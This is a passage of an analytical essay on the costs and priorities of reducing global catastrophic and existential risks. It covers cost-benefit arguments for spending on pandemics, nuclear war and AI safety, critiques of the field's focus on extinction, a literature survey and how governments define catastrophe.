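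Shulman and Thornley then propose a programme that costs less than $400 billion over a decade. Much of the money would go on vaccines, protective equipment and a network to look for new pathogens in waterways and wastewater. Measures against nuclear war and research on AI safety would cost perhaps $10 billion each. They assume that the whole programme would lower the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, and work out what that is worth:

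- The reduction saves about 180,000 American lives on average (0.001 × 5/9 × 330 million).
- At $7 million per life, the lowest value that the US Department of Transportation uses, this is worth about $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting by 7 per cent a year for ten years lowers it to $646 billion.
- About 80 per cent of the years of life saved belong to Americans who are already alive, so the benefit to them alone is about $517 billion.

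Even the last figure exceeds the cost. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic, which makes the benefits over five times the costs. The benefits are over 20 times the costs with the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3 per cent.

The weakest part of this argument is its estimate of how much the programme would reduce the risk. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine many worlds like ours and judge whether the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them (0.1 percentage points), rather than deriving the figure from evidence about each measure. But the programme would be worth its cost to Americans now alive if it reduced the risk by only 0.08 percentage points, about one twenty-fourth of the risk that Shulman and Thornley assume.

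That estimate may be too high. Ord's 10 per cent risk for AI includes futures where people lose control but survive. Counting every full-scale nuclear war as 5 billion deaths also relies on a disputed assumption about smoke. If only half of the AI catastrophes and half of the wars killed that many people, the total risk for the century would fall from 17 to about 10 per cent.

The case for more spending doesn't depend on Ord's estimates, though. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* applies the same method to the superforecasters' median forecasts, in a rough calculation that its author had not checked. With a value of $7 million per life and a 3 per cent discount rate, a 1 per cent relative reduction in the risk of catastrophe by 2050 would be worth $44 billion to the United States, and the same relative reduction in the risk of extinction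 would be worth $35 billion. Together they would be worth about $75 billion, after allowing for overlap, so a $400 billion programme would have to reduce both risks by about 5 per cent to justify its cost. This probably understates the benefit, because the calculation assumes that a catastrophe kills only 10 per cent of people.

Discounting matters much more if we count distant generations. At 3 per cent a year, saving a life 500 years from now is worth less than a two-millionth as much as saving one today. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) estimates the benefits of halving all non-natural catastrophic risk over the next century. Its main model uses a discount rate of zero and counts every human generation equally, which the paper treats as an ethical choice about whose lives count. Shulman and Thornley's argument doesn't require a government to accept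 that choice.

### Where a longtermist would spend more

Shulman and Thornley expect ordinary cost-benefit analysis and longtermism to support many of the same projects. Work on AI safety and preventing engineered pandemics could save many people now alive, and longtermists tend to consider AI and engineered pandemics the threats most likely to destroy humanity's future. Governments have spent so little on reducing these risks that the cheapest and most useful projects would be justified under either approach.

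The two approaches differ more on nuclear war. Ord gives a 5 per cent chance of a full-scale nuclear war within a century but only a 0.1 per cent chance that it causes an existential catastrophe. Preventing nuclear war is therefore a very good way to save lives but, judged by its direct effects, a less efficient way to protect the long-run future. With a fixed budget, a longtermist would probably move money from preventing nuclear war to reducing risks from AI and pandemics. Shulman and Thornley note some reasons not to move too much, since a war could leave humanity more vulnerable to other catastrophes and might change which societies shape the future.

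A longtermist would also keep spending after projects stopped being worthwhile for people now alive. Shulman and Thornley think this extra spending would reduce risk only a little further, partly because safety measures make each other less useful. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10 per cent chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1 per cent. Safer research that halves the chance of an outbreak lowers that risk by half a percentage point. A detection network that halves the chance of an outbreak becoming existential would also remove half a point on its own, but it removes only a quarter of a point if the safer research is already in place.

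The example shows why returns fall, but not that further reductions are unimportant. Someone who thinks the future may contain 10¹⁶ lives would still spend almost any amount to reduce the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. Shulman and Thornley's conclusion that ordinary analysis would lower existential risk "by almost as much" therefore depends on their judgement that the remaining projects are much less effective, which they give reasons for but do not measure.

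The two approaches differ most clearly on refuges, which might preserve the species while saving very few lives. Shulman and Thornley call such projects "pure longtermist goods" because they do little for the present generation. They would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis based only on the lives saved.

They propose counting what citizens would pay for moral reasons. People already pay to protect wilderness they never expect to visit, and might also pay to give humanity a better chance of continuing. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 each a year, that would justify spending up to $1.65 billion a year on refuges. Longtermists could try to persuade people to give more, but the government would spend only what citizens were willing to pay.

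### One budget, three uses

Suppose a government has $10 billion for the next decade and can spend it on diplomacy to prevent nuclear war, on food stores or on refuges. Spreading Ord's 5 per cent over the century gives roughly a 0.5 per cent chance of a full-scale war in that decade. The other assumptions are purely illustrative:

- A war kills 5 billion of the world's 8 billion people on average. One war in 100 kills everyone, and the rest remove an average of 2 per cent of the future's expected value.
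- Diplomacy lowers the chance of war by a fiftieth, from 0.5 to 0.49 per cent.
- Food stores keep an extra 50 million people alive, at $200 each. They also lower the lasting loss after a war with survivors from 2 to 1.9 per cent, but make no difference in a war that would kill everyone.
- Refuges hold 10,000 people, who survive half of the wars that would otherwise kill everyone. They then have an even chance of recovering the whole future, and otherwise recover none of it.

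Diplomacy saves an expected 500,000 lives (0.0001 × 5 billion), and food stores save about 250,000 (0.005 × 50 million). Refuges save about 30, given that a war is unlikely and most occupants would have died without them.

Diplomacy lowers the probability of war by 1 in 10,000, and a war would destroy about 3 per cent of the long-run future's expected value. Diplomacy therefore saves about 3 parts in a million of that value. The table compares this with the other options.

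| Use of $10 billion | Expected lives saved now | Reduction in the chance of extinction | Share of the future's value saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing war | 500,000 | 1 in a million | 3 in a million |
| Food stores | 250,000 | None | 5 in a million |
| Refuges | About 30 | 25 in a million | 12.5 in a million |

Someone who counts only people now alive would rank diplomacy first, then food stores, then refuges. Someone who cares only about avoiding extinction would rank refuges first, then diplomacy, and would see no use for food stores. A longtermist with a dual focus would also put refuges first but would prefer food stores to diplomacy.

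The longtermist ranking depends heavily on how often a war would kill everyone. If one war in 1,000 would do so, rather than one in 100, refuges save about 1.3 parts in a million of the future's value, compared with about 2 for diplomacy and 5 for food stores. Refuges then fall from first to last for a longtermist with a dual focus, but stay first for someone concerned only with extinction. With the other assumptions unchanged, refuges save the largest share of the future's value only if more than about one war in 250 would kill everyone. Studies of nuclear winter suggest that the true figure may well be lower than that.

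The value of refuges also depends on what their occupants would achieve. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, a forum post, objects that preventing extinction may mostly lead to futures that are only slightly better, such as one in which the last person dies a year later. This objection is weak against diplomacy, because a world that avoids a war keeps its cities, institutions and prospects, but it is much stronger against refuges. If the occupants had a 5 per cent chance of recovering the future instead of 50 per cent, refuges would save about 1.3 parts in a million even if one war in 100 killed everyone.

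A government that followed Shulman and Thornley might fund diplomacy, food stores and refuges if it had more than $10 billion. Using the lowest value per life and a 7 per cent discount rate, diplomacy would be worth about $73 billion to Americans and food stores about $37 billion, if Americans' share of the lives saved matched their share of the world's population. The lives saved by refuges would be worth only about $0.2 billion, even if every occupant was American and the government applied no discount. But $5 a year from each citizen would raise $16.5 billion over the decade, enough to build the refuges.

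## What a focus on extinction has left out of research and policy

In the example of the $10 billion budget, someone concerned only with extinction saw no use for food stores that would keep 50 million people alive. Several researchers think the study of catastrophic risk has made a similar mistake. They argue that the field has missed slower and more complicated ways humanity could fail because it asks first whether a danger could kill everyone. They also say the field has built one contested idea of a good future into work that is supposed to protect everybody.

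### Slow and combined failures

Researchers who study natural disasters often treat risk as the product of three things. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, applied the same formula to the survival of humanity:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure.

A hazard is an outside source of danger, such as an earthquake. Vulnerability is a weakness that makes a society more likely to break down, such as badly built houses. Exposure is where the two meet, so badly built houses are much more dangerous in an earthquake zone than elsewhere.

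Liu and colleagues thought that most work on existential risk had studied only hazards, mainly single events that could quickly cause human extinction. They agreed that such hazards exist. Only prevention would help against a few of them, such as a physics experiment that destroyed the planet. But if the three factors multiply, a modest hazard can do as much harm as an enormous one when it strikes a fragile enough society. For example, much of the world relies on a few staple crops, and power grids and factories in many countries run on similar control systems. A crop disease or a software flaw could therefore cause trouble almost everywhere at once.

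Liu and colleagues classify vulnerabilities by their origin. Some come with being human, such as needing food and air. Others result from omission, such as failing to prepare food sources for a volcanic winter, or from negligence, such as leaving security flaws in computer chips that everyone uses. Governments keep others on purpose. The United States, for example, keeps missiles ready to launch on warning of an attack, which makes an accidental war more likely but also makes its threat to retaliate more believable. Laws can do little about the need for food, but they can change launch procedures, a remedy that researchers would not find just by listing nuclear war as a hazard.

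Many hazards can cause harm through the same weakness, which is the best practical reason to study weaknesses. Suppose that five hazards each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction, always through a breakdown in food supplies. Eliminating one hazard lowers the total risk by 1 in 10,000. Halving the chance that food supplies break down lowers it by 2.5 in 10,000. If five teams each studied one hazard, they might all underrate the benefit of protecting food supplies.

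Liu and colleagues also warned that success against well-known hazards could create a false sense of security. Preventing nuclear war would be a hollow achievement, they wrote, if social strife or ecosystem collapse destroyed humanity a few decades later. But preventing the war might save billions of lives whatever happened afterwards, so only someone who cared about little besides humanity's final fate would call it hollow. Their view here is close to that of the people they criticise. They largely accept Bostrom's description of the outcomes to avoid and object that researchers have explored too few of the ways those outcomes could come about, so someone could accept their whole argument and still care only about extinction.

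Liu and colleagues offer weak evidence that slow failures lead to extinction or permanent ruin. They draw on histories of fallen civilisations and on the historian Niall Ferguson's suggestion that a society can look stable for a long time and then collapse after a small shock. But people survived all of those collapses, and Liu and colleagues don't estimate how often a slow failure would end in extinction or permanent ruin. They reply that separate civilisations have merged into one, so the next collapse could be worldwide. That is a good reason to doubt that past collapses are a reliable guide, but it doesn't show how a worldwide collapse would end.

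They also acknowledge that attempts to remove a weakness may create a new danger. For instance, AI surveillance might catch someone engineering a pandemic, but it might also help a dictator find opponents or reveal the hidden nuclear forces that each side relies on to deter the other.

### One moral outlook

The moral criticism came from inside the field, from Carla Zoe Cremer, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Luke Kemp, then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. *Democratising Risk* (2021) argues that the field had developed around a "techno-utopian approach" with three parts. The first is total utilitarianism, which rests on the total view. The second is strong longtermism, the view that the best choice is often the one with the best effects on the very distant future. The third is transhumanism, the view that there is value in becoming more than human, perhaps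 by redesigning our bodies or living as digital minds.

These ideas shape Bostrom's 2013 definition of existential catastrophe, which includes any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature. Under this definition, a future in which people lived sustainably and as equals for a billion years without major new technology would fall into the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would agree. They cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. They accept that an unpopular view may be true, but think it risky to rely on one outlook when so much is uncertain.

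Cremer and Kemp think this outlook also distorts which dangers get attention. Bostrom once called the great disasters of the past "mere ripples" because none had changed humanity's long-term fate. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody understands societies well enough to tell which catastrophes would change it. They also think that searching for a single hazard that could kill everyone favours speculative threats. People can still imagine an AI that kills everyone, because nobody has built one. Climate change is much better understood, and some writers have dismissed it as an existential risk after adding up its known effects and concluding that some people would survive.

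Cremer and Kemp would instead ask how much a process raises the overall chance of extinction, given the state of the world. One example is a plan to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The spraying might never threaten humanity directly, but if a war or a large volcanic eruption stopped it for long enough, the warming it had prevented could arrive very quickly, when people were least able to cope.

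Cremer and Kemp also worry about the remedies. In a 2019 paper, Bostrom considered whether some future inventions would be so destructive that only worldwide surveillance could contain them, perhaps with cameras and microphones that everyone had to wear. Cremer and Kemp fear that governments would use the threat of extinction to justify emergency powers and then keep them. They cite a study of natural disasters in which governments that used more emergency provisions had higher death tolls, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster. This danger is real, but it isn't specific to extinction. Another of their examples is the Patriot Act, which the United States passed after attacks that killed about 3,000 people.

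Cremer and Kemp's proposal is more favorable to research on extinction than the rest of their paper might suggest. They want researchers to study the causes of extinction and global catastrophe separately from the question of which futures are worth having, and they want citizens to have a say in that question through assemblies and votes. They concede that most people would probably agree on avoiding extinction, but think agreement on anything further would be much harder. In the summary printed with a 2024 version of the paper, they complain that the field defines existential risk by lost value and not by human extinction. Their moral criticism therefore applies mainly to the broad idea of existential catastrophe, and largely doesn't apply to research that simply asks what could kill everyone.

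That leaves a problem for people who, like Beckstead, worry about what survivors would do, because they can't say that a recovered world has worse values without judging which values are worse. A researcher who avoided these judgements could count deaths but could not explain what was wrong with a permanent and prosperous dictatorship. Cremer and Kemp suggest starting with dystopias that almost every moral theory rejects. That would cover the cruellest regimes, but people would still disagree about Forethought's example of a world government that makes the future 5 per cent worse.

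### What the research literature covers

We can check some of these criticisms' claims about what researchers study. In July 2024, for *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of academic work, for every document containing "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk", and found 3,437. They then used software to link documents that cited the same sources, giving less weight to sources that many of the documents cited, and to divide the resulting network into clusters.

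Some of the clusters had nothing to do with the end of the world, since authors also use "existential risk" for threats to a single patient or industry. The team removed these and kept 1,105 documents in ten clusters. About half of the original documents shared too few references with the rest to appear in the network, so the team looked through them by hand.

The yearly number of documents rose from about 10 in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. AI was the largest subject, closely followed by climate change. The literature covers other dangers unevenly, as the table shows.

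| Subject | Place in the literature | Likely reason, according to Jehn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI | About a quarter of each year's publications | Early researchers in the field were especially interested in it |
| Nuclear war | A few documents, but no cluster | Specialists were studying it long before these terms existed |
| Ecosystem collapse | A few scattered studies | A large community already studies it elsewhere |
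| Asteroids and comets | Largely missing | A large impact is unlikely soon, and its effects would resemble those of a nuclear winter |
| War between great powers | No document that examines it explicitly as a global catastrophic risk | None given, though political scientists study such wars |

This partly supports the critics. Nuclear war and ecosystem collapse are obvious examples of catastrophes that could leave survivors, yet researchers who claim to study the worst dangers have published little on either.

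But the search found only work that uses the field's own vocabulary. Jehn and colleagues list relevant research missing from their data, including the 2022 study of famine after nuclear war and a paper by Jehn himself on growing seaweed after a nuclear war. The survey probably misses even more work on AI, because many researchers in that area publish on internet forums instead of in journals. The field may therefore emphasize AI more than its measured share of a quarter.

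The results also contradict the charge that the field ignores survivors. One of the ten clusters, which began around 2015, studies how to feed people after a catastrophe that blocks sunlight or destroys infrastructure. Many of the field's most productive authors work on it, but the group is small, and losing a few of them could badly damage it.

These counts don't show how much of the field is about extinction, because they group documents mainly by subject. A paper on climate change, for example, may be about human extinction or about failed harvests. Most documents in the AI cluster focus on extinction, often without distinguishing it from other catastrophes.

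Other researchers may also be studying topics that this literature neglects. Jehn and colleagues cite a study of the United Nations' digital library in which 69 per cent of references to existential hazards were about nuclear war. It might be sensible for a small field to leave nuclear war to specialists, but some questions could then go unstudied. A scientist who models smoke from a nuclear war has no particular reason to ask whether the survivors would keep their democratic institutions, or whether a pandemic might follow.

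Spending may be more lopsided than publishing. Cremer and Kemp report that by December 2021 Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and $37 million for projects on global catastrophic risks. Not all of the AI money was for existential risk.

The complaint that a narrow group runs the field has better support. Sundaram and Mani (2025) reviewed the field for the United Nations' disaster office in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*. Authors in the United States and Britain produced 65 per cent of the publications they found, and authors in Africa produced 1 per cent. They knew of no institution in Asia or Africa devoted to the subject. People in places where harvests already fail might have asked different questions, though this imbalance doesn't show that the field's conclusions are wrong.

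### From extinction to concentrated power

Priorities may have changed since those data were collected. In May 2026 Hutchinson wrote that longtermists had been shifting their focus over the previous few years from extinction to dangers that most people would survive. Her main example is extreme concentration of power, in which a few people use AI to gain control that nobody else can challenge. She was reporting an impression and gave no figures for people or money.

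She suggests three changes in the world that might justify the move:

- Making AI systems share human aims looks more promising than it did ten years ago, and more people are working on it.
- AI has improved at a middling speed. Ambitious people have had time to see what controlling a superintelligence would be worth, but governments may not have had time to stop them.
- The US government is unusually opposed to AI safety laws and respects the separation of powers less than it used to.

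Hutchinson also lists causes that would explain the change without justifying it. The turmoil on OpenAI's board made the hunger for power in AI companies vivid, even for people who already knew about it in theory. Concentration of power also worries many people who find extinction far-fetched, so campaigners have an incentive to emphasise it. She gave non-extinction risks somewhat more priority than before, though she suspected this was partly because others were doing the same.

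Several readers gave other explanations. One thought the unusual period was two or three years earlier, when effective altruists had focused on extinction more than they did a decade ago. Another suggested that people who care mostly about extinction had stopped calling themselves longtermists. That would change the average longtermist's priorities without anyone changing their mind.

MacAskill replied with the only figures in the discussion, from his survey of participants at the Existential Security Summit in February 2026. He asked them to rank nine causes by where they would assign one highly capable person who could work on anything, then combined the rankings by giving points for each place. Concentration of human power through AI came first, followed by misaligned, power-seeking AI. AI's effects on how people reason and make decisions tied for third with governing the world after human-level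 AI arrives. Biological risks came fifth.

Only 16 people answered, and MacAskill warned that the respondents were probably not typical even of people at the summit. His question also measured something narrower than how bad each danger is. One more person can achieve more where few others are working, and he estimates that AI safety still gets 10 to 100 times as much money and skilled labour from this community as concentration of power does. So a participant could rank concentration of power first and still believe that an AI takeover would be more likely and worse.

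Even if the shift is real, it does little to fill the gaps that Jehn and colleagues found. Six of the nine causes are about AI, and the other three are biological risks, acausal trade and the governance of space. None is about nuclear war, climate change or food supplies. People who once feared that AI would kill everyone may now fear what its owners would do with it, but that differs from Beckstead's concern about the survivors of a war or pandemic.

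### Why extinction can still be a useful target

Some researchers chose to focus on extinction for practical reasons. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) reviewed 29 areas of technical AI research for ways to make extinction less likely. They wrote that extinction is a relatively concrete outcome and that people broadly agree on its importance, which helps keep discussions among computer scientists focused. They expected many of the same principles to apply to lesser catastrophes, and said that leaving out other harms was not a judgement of their importance.

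Agreement is the stronger of these reasons. Even Cremer and Kemp accept it, and about two-thirds of the Americans in Coleman and colleagues' surveys called extinction within a century bad. People can also support preventing extinction without sharing any vision of the far future. In *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), the minister and economist Andrew Leigh cites economist Charles Jones's model of how much to spend on reducing existential risk from AI. Under some assumptions, spending 1 per cent of national income a year is justified even if future generations count for nothing. In Jones's main version of that calculation, the figure is above 8 per cent.

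Concreteness is a weaker reason to focus on extinction. Extinction is easy to define, but that doesn't make it easy to say how AI would cause it. Critch and Krueger write that thinking about global catastrophes from AI involves a great deal of speculation, and the same is true of extinction. A precise definition helps researchers know whether they are discussing the same outcome, but it gives them no more evidence about how likely that outcome is.

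Hutchinson focuses on extinction because its effects are certain to last, whereas most attempts to shape the distant future fade within years or centuries as laws lapse, rulers die and later generations change their minds. She notes that AI might remove one of the usual limits on tyranny by making a dictator immortal, but technological change has also often upset the balance of power.

This argument needs care because the effect of preventing extinction may not be permanent, even though extinction is. If humanity faces a 1 per cent chance of extinction every century, people saved from extinction today have only about a 37 per cent chance of having descendants in 10,000 years. A constitution with a 1 per cent chance of being overthrown each century has the same chance of lasting that long, provided humanity survives. One of Hutchinson's readers added that if settling other stars made humanity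 almost impossible to wipe out, it could do the same for the settlers' institutions and ideas.

Another defence of the focus on extinction is that smaller disasters already have advocates. Leigh points out that voters can see a government respond to a crisis but can't see a catastrophe it prevented. Politicians therefore tend to deal with modest and familiar disasters first. Most people who would gain from humanity's survival are not yet born and can't vote, and each country can hope that others will pay for prevention. If so, a researcher or donor who wants to add something new has good reason to work on the extreme cases.

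But having a constituency doesn't guarantee enough preparation. Leigh himself notes that SARS, Ebola and several other outbreaks had given governments plenty of warning before COVID-19, yet many rich countries still lacked protective equipment and tests in early 2020. The potential survivors of a war that kills 99 per cent of people also seem to have few advocates. Few ministries plan for such a war, and voters have no more experience of it than of extinction. The political argument therefore favours work on all of the most extreme catastrophes, including those that leave survivors.

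### How governments draw the line

The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, as Sundaram and Mani quote it, covers threats whose consequences could include the failure or destruction of critical infrastructure or "significant harm to human civilization". This doesn't require working out whether people would survive or whether the harm would be permanent. Researchers usually set higher thresholds for a global catastrophe, which Sundaram and Mani give as between 10 and 25 per cent of the world's population.

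The Act's examples are severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change, and accidents or attacks involving new technologies. Sundaram and Mani say it is unclear how Congress chose them. The law led to a 2024 RAND assessment, which examined nearly the same dangers and named AI as one of them. The law and the assessment answer the complaint that official attention to extreme risk must leave out catastrophes with survivors, but Liu and colleagues' objection still applies because both list hazards rather than the weaknesses that could leave people vulnerable to several hazards.

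Leigh draws a much stricter line. For him, extinction means "No survivors, no recovery, no second act." He allows that a catastrophe with survivors could belong in the same category if it made recovery permanently impossible. His formula for the welfare of society is

W = E[∫ e^(−ρt) × u(cₜ) × Sₜ dt],

where E stands for the expected value, cₜ is consumption at time t, u is the well-being people get from it, and ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future. Sₜ is 1 while humanity survives and 0 after extinction. An ordinary disaster lowers consumption for a while, but extinction sets every later term to zero.

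The formula clearly distinguishes extinction from a recession but is less useful for the cases between them. Because Sₜ can only be 1 or 0, a war that left 80 million people alive would count as survival, and the formula could capture any lasting damage only as lower consumption. A permanent dictatorship that kept its subjects well fed might not count as a loss at all.

Leigh's strict definition also conflicts with one of his figures. Right after defining extinction as the complete loss of the species, he cites Ord's estimate that "such a catastrophe" has a 1 in 6 chance of happening this century. That estimate also covers catastrophes with survivors, so the chance of extinction alone should be lower. Cremer and Kemp had complained that journalists kept making this mistake. A government that budgeted for a 1 in 6 chance of everyone dying would be misreading Ord's estimate.

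The choice of definition affects which dangers get priority. Leigh uses Ord's estimates to single out AI and engineered pandemics, which make up about three-quarters of Ord's total risk, and he says little about nuclear war. Nuclear war plainly qualifies under the American law, whether or not its effects are permanent, but under Leigh's definition it counts only if it kills everyone or makes recovery impossible. Ord thinks that is far less likely than the war itself.
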